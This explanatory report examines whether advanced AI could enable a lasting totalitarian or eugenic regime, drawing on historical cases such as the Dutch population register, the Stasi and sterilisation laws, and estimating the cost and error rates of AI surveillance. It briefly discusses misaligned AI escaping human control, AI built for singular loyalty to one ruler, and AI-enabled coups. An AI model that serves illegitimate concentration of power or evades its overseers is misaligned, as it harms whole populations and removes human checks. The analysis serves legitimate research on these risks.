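# AI and the risk of a totalitarian or eugenic regime: the arguments and how they are assessed

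## What is meant by a totalitarian or eugenic regime, and the argument in outline

A totalitarian regime seeks to control every part of its subjects' lives, including what they say and believe, and enforces that control through surveillance and terror. Eugenics is the attempt to change a population's inherited traits by controlling who is born or who has children. Most people know both from twentieth-century history, but they have come up again in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI) because some researchers, officials and AI developers think advanced AI could let a ruler or small group watch everyone, rule without human supporters, force people into servitude or fix them in inherited ranks. "Advanced AI" here means AI that matches or exceeds human experts at most work, including planning and, through robots, physical work. Some who raise this concern think such a regime might never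 end.

Total surveillance, servitude and control of births can exist separately. Many slave-owning societies left their free citizens largely alone, and some countries that sterilised people by law in the twentieth century were democracies. This section therefore covers each term separately before the argument that connects them.

### Totalitarian and authoritarian rule

Mussolini's Fascists used "totalitarian" as a boast. In the 1950s political scientists took the word over for what Hitler's Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union had in common. The standard list comes from Friedrich and Brzezinski (1965), in *Totalitarian dictatorship and autocracy*, a book that the two political scientists first published in 1956. They held that totalitarian dictatorship was a new kind of government, different from older autocracies in its use of modern technology and its claim to mass support. In the second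 edition Friedrich and Brzezinski gave it six traits, each of which props up the others:

- an elaborate ideology that covers everything and promises a perfected society
- a single mass party, typically under one man
- a system of terror, physical or psychic, run by the party or the secret police
- near-complete control of mass communication
- a similar control of weapons
- central direction of the economy

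Four of Friedrich and Brzezinski's six features of totalitarian dictatorship involve technology. They also described such dictatorship as, in a sense, autocracy adapted to twentieth-century industrial society. If so, a large change in technology could change what kind of dictatorship is possible, which is roughly what people now fear from AI.

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt had defined totalitarianism more narrowly in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951). She recognised only two full cases, Nazi Germany from 1938 and the Soviet Union after 1929, and treated the new communist governments of eastern Europe as extensions of the Soviet one. She identified totalitarianism by its goal of permanently dominating every individual in every sphere of life, and by terror that keeps growing after resistance has ended. The police start with real opponents, then turn on people who count as enemies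 under the ideology whatever they have done, such as Jews or members of a supposed class, and finally pick victims at random. Arendt saw the camps as laboratories where the regime tested how far it could destroy a person's capacity to act spontaneously.

In his 2008 chapter *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan offers an explanation for why such different traits keep occurring together. He argues that rulers in Russia, Germany and China needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used the rest to turn ordinary people with selfish concerns into willing servants. People do not want to change that much, so the ruler has to threaten them, and the main way to make threats credible is to carry them out on a massive scale. Some people cannot change at all (an aristocrat can't acquire proletarian origins), and for them the regime builds special prisons or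 resorts to mass murder. The party, the propaganda and the all-embracing ideology follow from the same goal of remaking people.

If Caplan is right, the simplest version of the worry about AI is incomplete. AI that makes power easy to hold gives its owner no reason to remake people. A perfectly secure dictator might leave them alone, and the wish to control what they believe would have to come from something other than the need to stay in power.

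In 1964 the political scientist Juan Linz, writing about Franco's Spain, described a kind of dictatorship, the authoritarian regime, that leaves people alone up to a point. It tolerates a limited range of independent groups. It has a general mentality rather than a guiding ideology, and it doesn't constantly mobilize the population for rallies and campaigns. A leader or small group rules within limits that are vague on paper but fairly predictable in practice. In this report, an authoritarian regime is a government that its subjects cannot vote out but that leaves much of private life alone as long as nobody challenges it.

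The word "seeks" in the definition of a totalitarian regime matters, because no government has ever achieved total control. Historians of Nazi Germany found that local party leaders could make townspeople attend meetings and feign enthusiasm, but that both sides largely understood it as a charade. Research on Stalin's Soviet Union found similar limits to control. Partly for this reason, many political scientists lost interest in the concept. Friedrich himself eventually dropped terror from his definition, after the communist governments of the 1960s had come to rely on it less. Leonard Schapiro defended the concept in 1972, arguing that totalitarianism comes in degrees. That seems the more useful way to treat it here, since the claim about AI is largely that rulers who want total control might now get closer to it than earlier rulers did.

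Stable totalitarianism is a totalitarian regime that lasts for many centuries or forever. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a problem profile from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, singles it out because people under a brutal government can normally hope for its fall, but people under a stable totalitarian regime could not. Lock-in is the more general term for a situation in which nobody can any longer change a set of rulers, values or institutions. A locked-in government need not be totalitarian, or even cruel.

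### Slavery and eugenics

The Slavery Convention, a League of Nations treaty of 1926, defines slavery as the "status or condition" of a person over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". "Condition" covers people held as property even where no law permits it. "Any or all" means that a master need not have every power of an owner, so a person can be a slave even if nobody may sell them. Forced labour is a wider category that covers any work exacted under threat, including the work of conscripts on a road gang, who are usually not slaves.

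Two distinctions within eugenics are often confused. The first is whether a government compels its subjects or parents choose for themselves. The second is between "positive" eugenics, which tries to produce more children with traits that someone considers good, and "negative" eugenics, which tries to produce fewer with traits that someone considers bad. The terms don't imply approval or disapproval. A law that orders the sterilisation of people with an inherited illness is compulsory and negative, while an order to chosen couples to have children would be compulsory and positive. Parents who use embryo selection (testing the genes of several embryos and choosing which to implant) to avoid a fatal disease are making a negative choice, while parents who use it to select for height are making a positive one.

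Many people would refuse to call the parents' choices eugenics. Others accept the word but deny that it condemns anything, and some philosophers speak of "liberal eugenics". Many cases also fall between compulsion and choice, such as when governments pay bonuses or insurers pressure couples. The term "eugenic regime" refers to a government that imposes eugenics on its subjects. Who decides may matter for politics as well as for ethics. In a passage that 80,000 Hours reproduces, Caplan judges that cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality would make a lasting world tyranny less likely if parents were free to use it, and more likely if governments regulated it extensively.

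Inherited rank is a separate matter again. A ruler can freeze families into castes by decree without touching anyone's genes.

### Three hard cases

Classical Sparta shows that a society can be slave-holding and perhaps eugenic without most of the apparatus of a modern dictatorship. Spartan citizens lived off the helots, a subject population that farmed the land and whom they kept down by violence. An individual Spartan could not sell his helots abroad, but Spartans collectively exercised enough of an owner's powers to meet the 1926 definition of slavery. Plutarch, writing about five centuries later, reports that elders inspected newborn boys and had the weak ones left to die. If that happened (historians have doubts), it was compulsory negative eugenics. The city also took over the upbringing of citizens' sons and made grown men eat together. Sparta is a partial case by the looser definition,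 but it fails Friedrich and Brzezinski's test fairly badly because it had two kings, a council and an assembly, with no dictator, mass party or means of mass communication.

North Korea comes closer to the full list than Sparta does. It has the party, the leader, the official ideology, the police terror and the monopoly of weapons and media. It fits less well on central direction of the economy, because many households have lived partly off private markets since the famine of the 1990s. The government also classifies families by their ancestors' political record, a system called *songbun*, which affects where people live and what work they get. This rank is inherited, but it isn't eugenics because it tracks loyalty and not biology. A United Nations commission of inquiry reported in 2014 that North Korean officials had forced abortions on women sent back from China who were pregnant by Chinese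 men, and that practice does fit the definition of eugenics.

The third case is an imaginary state that watches everyone all the time and holds free elections. Its voters can remove the government, so the regime is neither totalitarian nor authoritarian. The state may still engage in authoritarian practices if authoritarianism is also treated as a set of practices that any government may adopt, as Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) suggest in *From Democracies to Autocracies*. They compared six AI systems, one each from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They had expected the features that enable authoritarian practice to differ sharply between democracies and autocracies, but found such features in both, in varying mixtures. These included officials reusing administrative data for policing and human oversight that failed because users did not comply with it.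 Six systems, chosen partly because public documents about them existed, are not enough to show how common this is. They do suggest that a state can have the tools of authoritarian rule well before it has an authoritarian regime. The imaginary state avoids being classed as authoritarian only while its elections stay free, and a government that decided to rig them would already have the surveillance system in place.

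### How the concern developed

Caplan sketched the modern version at Econlib (2005), an economics website, in a summary of the chapter he was writing for the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He asked whether the main totalitarian regimes had been short-lived inherently or by accident, and settled on succession as the key to longevity. He warned against any technology that would help a regime with succession, and against movement towards world government. At Econlib (2008) he repeated his estimate of a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last a thousand more. Allan Dafoe (2018) tied the concern firmly to AI in *AI Governance*, a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which put "robust totalitarianism" first among four sources of catastrophic risk. He wrote that lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons,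 and sensors and digital traces everywhere could move power from publics to elites, especially leaders, and leave democracies open to "totalitarian backsliding, capture, and consolidation". Dafoe thus added the question of how free countries might become tyrannies to Caplan's main question of how tyrannies survive. Few people followed this up at first. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Totalitarianism*, whose references run to 2022, says that no detailed analysis of AI's effect on the risk yet existed. In its 2024 profile, 80,000 Hours put the risk below 1% on a rough calculation and still knew of nobody working on stable totalitarianism full time. The emphasis has since moved to concentrated power more generally. In 2025 researchers at Forethought, a research group in Oxford, examined AI-enabled coups, in which a small group illegitimately seizes a state by relying on AI instead of the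 human supporters earlier plotters relied on. In 2026 Sania and colleagues wrote about authoritarian practices in democracies.

Dafoe also lists a better-known concern, AI systems "not fully aligned with human values", as a separate source of catastrophe. Such systems would pursue ends that nobody chose, and people in general would lose control. The concern here is about systems that do as they are told, where the danger comes from the people giving the orders. In the extreme form, called singular loyalty, AI systems are built to obey one person or small group above the law. A remedy for one danger can worsen the other, since making AI perfectly obedient reduces the danger of machines seizing power but may give a would-be dictator the obedient systems he lacked.

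The distinction between people using AI to rule and AI itself ruling is unclear in at least one case. 80,000 Hours imagines a dictator who instructs an AI system to keep pursuing his goals after he dies. No living person would then be in charge. It still makes sense to count this as people using AI to rule other people, since the system would be carrying out a person's plan, though the distinction would hardly matter to anyone living under it.

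### The argument in four premises

Writers put the general argument in different ways. 80,000 Hours, for example, name three forces that have brought totalitarian regimes down: competition from outside, resistance inside, and succession. It is worth splitting internal resistance into the cost of finding opponents and the need for other people's help, because different technologies bear on each. The argument then runs:

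1. **Regimes of this kind have arisen.** Totalitarian governments, slave-holding states and compulsory eugenic programmes are all matters of record. ("The historical cases the argument draws on" tests this.)
2. **Four things limited them.** Watching people was expensive, rulers depended on the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, rival states could defeat or outdo them, and rulers died. (The same section tests this against the cases.)
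3. **Advanced AI could weaken each limit.** ("Surveillance and propaganda" and "What existing surveillance systems show" deal with the cost of watching, "Could a ruler do without soldiers, officials and workers?" with cooperation, and "Could such a regime last indefinitely?" with rivals and succession. "Eugenics" asks the related question of what AI adds to control over births.)
4. **Someone able to use AI this way would do so.** ("Enslavement" tests whether a ruler would still want forced labour, and "Who is expected to build such a regime" tests who might have both the means and the motive.)

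The conclusion is that such a regime could arise again, reach further into people's lives than its predecessors, and last longer. "How researchers judge whether such a regime is plausible" covers how likely this is when the premises are taken together.

How much of the third premise the argument needs depends on its conclusion. Cheap surveillance and a loyal robot army might be enough for a terrible decade in one country, but a regime that lasts for millennia also has to deal with rivals and succession. Caplan points out that these two limits are connected. A state with free neighbours must either expose its future leaders to outside ideas that may soften them, or shut those ideas out and fall dangerously behind. In a post at Econlib (2010), he blames the end of the Soviet Union on a generation of half-hearted communists who weren't ruthless enough to keep power. A regime without rivals would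 not face that choice, so removing the competition would also make succession easier.

AI might also strengthen some of the limits on rulers' power. Dafoe mentions personal AI advisers that would make citizens better informed, and tools that would help people with neglected political views find one another and organise. He adds that encryption might allow a state to search data for evidence of crime without anyone reading the data. Whether these developments would offset what rulers gain is an empirical question that usual statements of the argument tend to omit.

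The fourth premise depends on whether people willing to use such tools will control them, and whether anyone else can stop them. It is the easiest premise to accept too quickly, because many past rulers would have used them. 80,000 Hours treats whether someone will try and whether the technology would permit it as separate uncertainties. It also thinks most attempts would fail, partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist.

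## The historical cases the argument draws on

Nobody seriously disputes the first premise, that such regimes have arisen. 80,000 Hours opens its profile with the Khmer Rouge, who murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's people in four years, and goes on to the Holocaust and the famines under Stalin and Mao. The second premise is that the cost of watching people, the need for helpers, foreign rivals and the ruler's death held such regimes back. It needs more checking, as does the assumption, often made with it, that these rulers did as much harm as their technology allowed and would have done more with better machines. Writers on AI usually support this assumption with the punched cards of Nazi Germany and the secret police of East Germany. They mention sterilisation laws and South Africa's racial register less often, though these are closer to what people fear from a eugenic regime or one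 with inherited ranks.

### Punched cards and population registers

Nazi officials counted Germany's Jews in two censuses. The 1933 census asked about religion. In 1939 a supplementary card asked about the descent of all four grandparents, so the count also included converts from Judaism and people who had never thought of themselves as Jewish. Clerks recorded the answers as holes punched in cards, which electric Hollerith machines sorted and counted. Dehomag, the German subsidiary of the American company IBM, supplied the machines.

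Sania and colleagues cite the Nazis' use of IBM punched-card machines as a classic example of an anti-democratic regime using technology to keep control. The journalist Edwin Black made the claim famous with his 2001 book *IBM and the Holocaust*. In a later article, *IBM's Role in the Holocaust*, he calls the company's part pivotal in all six phases of the crime, from identifying Jews to killing them. His main comparison is between the Netherlands and France, both under occupation. The Netherlands had a well-established punched-card system, and about 73% of its Jews died. In France, the official in charge of the machines, René Carmille, never delivered the lists of Jews, and about 25% died.

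Historians who reviewed the book accepted only part of this. Friedländer (2001), in *Was IBM Good For the Jews?*, agreed that officials in Germany and the territories it annexed used Hollerith machines to identify Jews by ancestry, and thought the resulting lists were probably the basis for the orderly deportations from those areas. He did not think the machines explained the gap between the Netherlands and France. Police in France found the foreign Jews without Carmille's lists, while most French Jews escaped, and the absence of machines can't explain both outcomes. David Cesarani, reviewing the book for Times Higher Education, pointed out that people had collected the data and the machines only processed it faster. He added that Black had ignored how much the two occupations differed in character, terrain and timing.

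Further east, where most of the victims lived, the machines mattered even less. The Germans took a census of Warsaw's Jews in October 1939 and had the results within two days, probably thanks to Hollerith equipment. They used the figures to limit food and conscript labour. But when they began deporting 6,000 people a day from the city in July 1942, they did not need alphabetical lists. In most of Poland, the Baltic countries and the occupied Soviet territories, as Friedländer notes, they ordered Jews to report to a certain place at a certain time.

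The Dutch case is better evidence about records than about machines. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) collects ten cases in which officials misused population data or tried to build systems prone to misuse. In the 1930s the Dutch statistical office was setting up a register that would follow every resident "from cradle to grave", to help town halls and social researchers. By early 1941, under the occupation, its head, J. L. Lentz, had adapted the register to produce special registers of Jews and Gypsies. The Germans ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to come forward, and hardly anyone refused. Some 160,820 people registered, and the Nazis classed about 140,000 of them as Jews.

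This took a modest number of clerks, including 25 typists from the Jewish Council, the body through which the Germans passed orders to Jews. It also took months, and the German security police lost patience and demanded lists directly from the town halls. Officials stamped a "J" on Jews' identity cards, so any policeman who checked a card could see that its holder was registered as Jewish. According to Lernen aus der Geschichte, a German website for history teachers, the Germans deported 107,000 Jews from the Netherlands and murdered about 102,000 of them.

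Croes (2006), in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*, gives the comparison that historians have been trying to explain:

| Country | Jews in the country | Share who died | German administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | about 140,000 | 73% | civilian, with many SS and Nazi Party men |
| Belgium | about 66,000 | 40% | military |
| France | about 320,000 | 25% | military, alongside the French government at Vichy |

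Seltzer and Anderson think the register played an important part in the Dutch figure. Their best evidence is that Jewish refugees living in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, which they attribute to refugees avoiding registration. Croes checked this by matching municipal lists from 1941 and 1942 against a memorial book of the dead. Outside Amsterdam, where German Jews held key posts on the Jewish Council, he found that German Jews were no more likely to survive than Dutch Jews. Jews of other nationalities did survive more often, but the comparison between refugees and Dutch Jews is much weaker evidence for the register's role than it first appears.

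There are several rival explanations. The cooperation of local officials can't be the full explanation, since the occupiers left daily business to local authorities in all three countries, according to EHRI's *General Introduction Part II*, a teaching text from a European network of Holocaust archives. The historian J. C. H. Blom pointed to the zeal of the civilian administration and to a crowded country with no forests to hide in and no friendly border, but gave most weight to an efficient bureaucracy with nearly complete records and identity cards that were hard to forge. Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller stressed how the Germans ran the deportations. In Belgium they used so much force at the start that many Jews went into hiding, while in the Netherlands they relied more on deception.

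Croes tested several of these explanations against the differences in survival between Dutch provinces. The share of Jews who survived ranged from about 20% in Drenthe to 56% in Zeeland, although officials had registered Jews in the same way everywhere. He concludes that registration cannot explain the low Dutch survival rate. That conclusion seems to me to go too far.

A factor shared by every Dutch town can't explain differences in survival between the towns, but it can still lower survival in all of them, and a comparison within one country can't detect that. His figures do show that registration did not make death certain.

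How hard people hunted for Jews in hiding did vary. Survival was lower where more of the local policemen were pro-German. In Amsterdam, the Henneicke Column, 54 Dutch Nazis working for bounties, caught about 8,370 Jews. Across the Netherlands, the Germans and their helpers caught at least 12,000 people in hiding, against at most 8,240 in Belgium, where a similar number hid. In the province of Utrecht, the hunt fell mostly to loosely supervised Dutch detectives, who let many Jews go, sometimes for money. About half of the province's Jews survived. The register probably made the killing easier, by an amount nobody has measured, but people still had to search for the Jews in hiding.

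Rwanda shows that a register needs little machinery. In the 1930s Belgian colonial officials used one to assign people fixed identities as "Hutu" or "Tutsi", categories that had been fairly fluid. The system, including its identity cards, remained in use after colonial rule ended. Local offices were still sending monthly reports and lists by ethnicity to the capital when the genocide began in April 1994. Seltzer and Anderson report that the organisers used this information to plan and carry out killings, though as of 2001 nobody had established its role in detail.

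### The Stasi

The East German Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, is the usual benchmark for how many people it takes to watch a population. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff and 189,000 informers in a country of 16.4 million, or one employee for every 180 inhabitants and one informer for every 87. Counts of informers vary with the year and who is included. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) uses lower figures for the 1980s, 85,000 staff and 142,000 informers.

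Stasi informers kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. The Stasi also tapped telephones, but it regarded informers as its main weapon. It preferred quiet methods to open violence. It spread distorted stories about people, blocked promotions and kept students out of university. The families of dissidents regularly got into trouble too.

People cite the Stasi to show how much labour surveillance used to take, and therefore how much a ruler would gain by automating it. The Stasi did need a large staff, but the Gestapo had only about 7,000 in 1937 for a population of more than 60 million. The historian Robert Gellately found in its Würzburg files that many cases began with a tip from an ordinary member of the public, so a regime can terrorise a country with few police if enough people are willing to denounce others.

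The Stasi also left damage that outlasted it, and Lichter and colleagues tried to measure how much. The Stasi may have recruited more informers in places that were already troubled, so comparing heavily spied-on counties with others would mislead. The researchers therefore used differences between Stasi districts. East Germany's central leadership made nearly all policy, but each Stasi district office decided for itself how to secure its territory, so two neighbouring counties on either side of a district border could be alike in most respects but have quite different numbers of informers. To remove the influence of a county's own troubles, the researchers predicted its informer density from the average in the rest of its district. They then followed East Germans in a long-running household survey, grouping them by where they had lived before the Berlin Wall fell.

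In the average county, informers made up 0.38% of the population. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, or 0.14 percentage points, lowered trust in strangers by a tenth of a standard deviation. It also lowered income by 84 euros a month and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. People from more heavily watched counties took less interest in politics and were less likely to start a business.

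The effect on trust is small, though it is striking that it was still detectable more than a decade later. The study compares areas with more spying to areas with less, so we can't infer from it what East Germany would have been like without the Stasi. The comparison also works only if nothing else that mattered changed at the district borders. The result is about informers, whose job was to betray people who trusted them, so a state that watched people through cameras and software might damage trust less.

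The regime fell anyway. In June 1989 a Stasi report counted about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 members, so the leadership knew roughly who its organised opponents were. That summer Hungary began letting East Germans out to the West, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, would not send troops to save the government. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig and the security forces held back. The Wall opened a month later, and protesters occupied Stasi offices before the staff could destroy all the files. Surveillance had kept the leadership well informed, but it could not secure Soviet military support or ensure that East German forces would shoot protesters.

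### Compulsory sterilisation

Indiana passed the first American law for compulsory sterilisation in 1907. Virginia's law of 1924 reached the Supreme Court in *Buck v. Bell* (1927), where eight of nine justices allowed the state to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman in a state institution whom doctors had labelled feeble-minded. The legal historian Paul Lombardo later showed that Buck had become pregnant after a rape, that her lawyer was working with the law's supporters, and that her daughter, supposedly the third generation of "imbeciles", did well at school. More than 30 states had such laws at some point, and doctors sterilised over 60,000 people under them, about a third in California.

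The German law of July 1933 was compulsory from the start and operated on a far larger scale. Doctors reported patients to special courts, each made up of a judge and two physicians, which could order sterilisation for nine conditions. The vaguest of these, "congenital feeble-mindedness", was also the most used. The historian Gisela Bock estimates that about 400,000 people were sterilised. Cesarani mentions that Hollerith machines helped to sort Germans for sterilisation, but the programme relied mainly on medical files, hearings and ordinary surgery.

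In the autumn of 1939 Hitler authorised doctors to kill disabled patients, in the programme now known as T4. Institutions filled in a short form for each patient, and medical assessors marked the forms for life or death, usually without seeing the person. Staff at six killing centres gassed about 70,000 people. Hitler halted the gassings in August 1941, after relatives and churchmen had protested, but doctors and nurses went on killing patients with drugs and starvation. Some of the T4 staff later ran the death camps at Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka, which is one reason the historian Henry Friedlander treated the murder of the disabled as the start of Nazi genocide.

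Sterilisation did not always lead to killing, as Sweden shows. Its laws of 1934 and 1941 stayed in force under elected governments until the mid-1970s, and doctors sterilised about 63,000 people, more than nine in ten of them women. Many wanted the operation, especially in later years. Officials seldom used physical force, but they could make sterilisation a condition of leaving an institution or getting an abortion. After newspaper articles caused a scandal in 1997, the government offered the victims compensation. Germany differed from Sweden in its dictatorship, the war and its official doctrine that some lives were a burden, rather than in its technology.

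People cite these laws to show that respectable governments will act on bad biology. The laws are strong evidence of that, but poor evidence that a state could reshape its population. Even on the generous assumption that a single recessive gene causes a condition, so that only people with two copies have it, stopping every affected person from having children would reduce the condition slowly. If the harmful version starts as a fraction *q* of all copies of the gene, it falls to *q*/(1 + *nq*) after *n* generations. For a condition that affects one person in a hundred, *q* is 0.1, and cutting that rate to one in a thousand takes about 22 generations, or more than 500 years. It takes this long because most copies are in healthy carriers, whom nobody can identify by looking. The geneticist R. C. Punnett published calculations of this kind in 1917, before most of the sterilisations took place.

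In this case, the lack of technology held officials back only from their stated aim. They had all they needed to mutilate people, but they knew too little about heredity to produce the population they wanted. Genetic testing and embryo selection bear on that problem.

### Rank by law in South Africa

South Africa's Population Registration Act of 1950 classified every resident by race as white, "Coloured" or "Native", with further subdivisions later. The classification determined where people could live, whom they could marry, which schools they could attend and whether they could vote for the national parliament. Seltzer and Anderson note that F. W. de Klerk, the last president of the apartheid era, called the act the "cornerstone" of the system. Officials classified people mainly by their appearance and how their community regarded them. They sometimes assigned members of the same family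 to different races, and they reclassified some people every year.

For Africans, the register was combined with the pass system. A 1952 law required them to carry a reference book recording their identity, employer and permission to be in a given area, which police could demand at any time. The sociologist Michael Savage counted more than 17 million arrests or prosecutions under the pass laws between 1916 and 1984. Such a system needs many police officers and magistrates, as well as employers who sign the books.

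The apartheid government's computers became notorious because American and British firms supplied them, and campaigners in the 1970s and 1980s pressed the firms to leave. The government eventually computerised its population records, but it had already been classifying people and enforcing the pass laws for years. The historian Keith Breckenridge describes how an early attempt at complete records, a central bureau meant to hold the fingerprints of every African, fell hopelessly behind with its filing. The police continued to enforce the laws by checking the pass books people carried.

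Earlier states had used metal tags to identify people. In 1884, officials on the San Carlos reservation in Arizona gave each Apache man a numbered brass tag whose shape showed his tribe, and punished anyone caught without it. Seltzer and Anderson quote an officer who identified some deer poachers by walking along a line of men and reading their tags.

Apartheid shows that a modern state can fix inherited rank in law for four decades and use records to enforce it, but not that computers made this possible or could make it last. The government gave up the passes in 1986, when it could no longer keep Africans out of the cities whose employers wanted their labour, and parliament repealed the registration act in 1991 amid strikes, sanctions and negotiations with the opposition. White South Africans depended on the people the law ranked lowest, which gave those people leverage that record-keeping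 couldn't remove.

### How far the analogy holds

Paper records and ordinary bureaucracy were enough for most of these crimes. The Khmer Rouge needed even less, and killed largely through hunger, overwork and hand tools. AI would add little to a regime's ability to murder people who are easy to find and have nowhere to go, because a lack of technology isn't what stops it.

The choice of cases can also mislead, because people remember the registers that were used in a genocide. Denmark had population registers too, and German agents had stolen the Jewish community's address list, yet in October 1943 Danes helped about 7,000 Jews escape by boat to Sweden. The Germans deported fewer than 500. The lists mattered less than what neighbours and officials were willing to do and how close neutral Sweden was.

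Of the four limits in the second premise, foreign rivals are the clearest in these cases. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge regime. No case was decided directly by a ruler's death, although the change of leaders in Moscow helped bring down East Germany. The cost of surveillance was a real burden for East Germany and a much lighter one for Nazi Germany.

The need for cooperation is harder to judge. Seltzer and Anderson examined why statisticians helped with abuses and concluded that career opportunism and professional zeal mattered more than ideology, patriotism or fear. Helpers of that sort are easy to find, and they even include Carmille, the hero of Black's account, because he proposed large new registers under the occupation. But when people refused, or merely looked away, they could save thousands of lives, as in Utrecht and Denmark, and in Leipzig they helped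 to end a regime.

The analogy therefore supports the argument only if AI can do something that clerks and card files could not. It might, for example, find people whom no list identifies. About 16,000 Jews survived the occupation of the Netherlands in hiding, and a system that could detect hidden people from their food supplies, movements or contacts might have led to many of their deaths. After the war the Dutch authorities removed religion from the census and the population register, reasoning that a state cannot misuse information it has never recorded. That protection would fail against software able to infer a person's religion or politics from other data. China's surveillance of Xinjiang is the closest present-day test.

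AI would change more by replacing the people who might refuse orders than by helping the clerks, which would only make an old kind of regime more efficient. A punched-card machine still needed an operator, who could fail to deliver the lists, and someone still had to make the arrests. If AI did the work of the detectives in Utrecht and the troops in Leipzig, it would remove a limit that none of these regimes escaped.

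## Surveillance and propaganda: can AI make it cheap to control a whole population?

The Stasi needed informers to hear what people said in kitchens and canteens, and software might now do that listening. The argument that AI could make it cheap to control a whole population runs:

1. Watching people used to take other people, so a ruler could watch only some of his subjects closely.
2. AI can read, listen, and identify faces and voices at little cost, so a ruler could watch all of them.
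3. People who know that the state is watching do not organise against it.
4. Persuasion tailored to each person does part of the rest, by winning over people whom fear would only silence.

People who want to resist a regime have to find one another, argue and plan. In *Into the darkness?*, the philosopher Chris Bertram (2026) imagines AI analysing all of that in real time and sending police to arrest them. He also doubts that anyone could hide a regime's victims, because extra people in a basement would change the readings from the building's "smart" devices. Bertram presents this as a fear and says he would like it to be unfounded.

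Some evidence suggests that people who feel watched hold back. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) repeats a warning that language models could sort political dissent automatically, and that people censor themselves when they believe they are being monitored. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell sharply after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in 2013. But reading an article is a private act with little at stake. The crowds in Leipzig knew about the Stasi and marched anyway, so surveillance seems to discourage organising without always preventing it.

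### The price of reading everything

Sania and colleagues hold that AI dramatically reduces the cost and labour of surveillance. A rough calculation supports them, at least for reading. Matthias Mehl and colleagues had American and Mexican students carry small recorders, and reported in 2007 that the students spoke about 16,000 words a day. Language models process text in fragments called tokens, and English takes roughly four tokens for every three words. In 2025 Google listed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, at $0.10 per million input tokens.

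| Quantity | Amount |
|---|---|
| Words spoken per person per day | 16,000 |
| Tokens per person per day | about 21,300 |
| Tokens per year for 100 million people | about 779 trillion |
| Cost at $0.10 per million tokens | about $78 million |

That is 78 cents per person per year. Having the model also write a short daily note on everyone would add a few million dollars. A secret police force with as many staff per inhabitant as the Stasi would have about 556,000 employees in a country this size, and $78 million would pay each of them $140 a year. A better model at thirty times the price would cost $2.3 billion, which many governments could still afford.

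But the calculation assumes a written record of everything people said, and most speech is never written down. It takes nearly two hours to say 16,000 words. When OpenAI began selling transcription in 2023, it charged $0.006 a minute. At that price, transcribing the country's speech would cost about $23 billion a year, 300 times as much as reading it. A state could pay far less by running free transcription software on its own computers, but transcription would probably still cost more than reading. It also works badly when several people talk at once in a noisy room.

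The state also has to record what people say. Text messages are already written down, and phone calls pass through networks that a state can tap. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that software now transcribes phone conversations for SORM, the surveillance system of Russia's security service. Face-to-face conversations are harder to record. Phones have microphones, but constant recording drains the battery, and people can leave their phones in another room.

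The largest omission is the cost of acting on what the software finds. People still have to question suspects and search flats. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), points out that the Chinese Communist Party's control also relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police. AI has made one part of surveillance very cheap, but the total saving depends on how much of the remaining work still needs people.

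### A million false alarms

Suppose that a country has 100 million adults, of whom 10,000 are organising against the government. Software correctly flags 99% of the organisers and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. It would then flag:

- 9,900 organisers (99% of 10,000)
- 999,900 other people (1% of 99,990,000)

About one in a hundred of the roughly one million people on the list is an organiser. Because organisers are so rare, a program that is right 99% of the time would still be wrong about half the people it accuses.

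One common reply is that a tyrant may not mind arresting innocent people. Stalin's police arrested about 1.5 million people in 1937 and 1938, close to 1% of the Soviet population. Most had done nothing, and Stalin kept power. The threat of arrest also still deters people despite these mistakes. If the police arrested everyone on the list in the example, an organiser would face a 99% chance of arrest and anyone else a 1% chance, so people would still be safer staying out of politics.

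But a million arrests can turn people against the regime, including the prisoners' families and employers and the many prisoners who had been loyal. Every predictive system needs a threshold for raising an alarm. If it is low, officials punish many innocent people and provoke a backlash, and if it is high, they miss real threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this a calibration dilemma. They expect rulers to swing between tightening and abrupt loosening, and give China as their example.

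This is a real problem for a government that arrests everyone its software flags, but it can instead refuse them passports, call them in for a talk, or just watch them more closely. These measures are much less likely than arrests to provoke protests.

Another reply is that the state can check again. If a second test had the same accuracy and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would leave 9,801 organisers and 9,999 other people on the list. A third such test would leave 9,703 organisers and about 100 others. But a second program reading the same conversations would not be independent. Both programs would flag a journalist who covers protests, or a loyal official who jokes about the leader, for the same reason. If the second program cleared only half of the people wrongly flagged, nearly 500,000 would remain.

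Better checks use different evidence. An officer spending half a day on each flagged person could check about 450 people a year, so about 2,200 officers could check the whole list in a year. A police force could also have chatbots pose as fellow dissidents and invite each suspect to a meeting. Most innocent people would ignore the invitation. Once the trick became known, real dissidents would also stop trusting strangers, which would help the police.

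So false positives are a serious drawback to punishing people automatically, but they don't protect organisers from a state that is willing to investigate the people it flags. They matter far more if the software is much less accurate than the example assumes. Nobody has shown that any system can identify political organisers with 99% accuracy, and there is a particular reason to expect dictatorships to struggle with this.

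### What frightened people hide

Frightened people lie about what they think. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, and he used it to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many who took part. Another economist, Ronald Wintrobe, described the problem this creates for rulers, which he called the dictator's dilemma. The more a ruler frightens people, the less he can learn from their expressions of support, because his enemies applaud as well as his friends.

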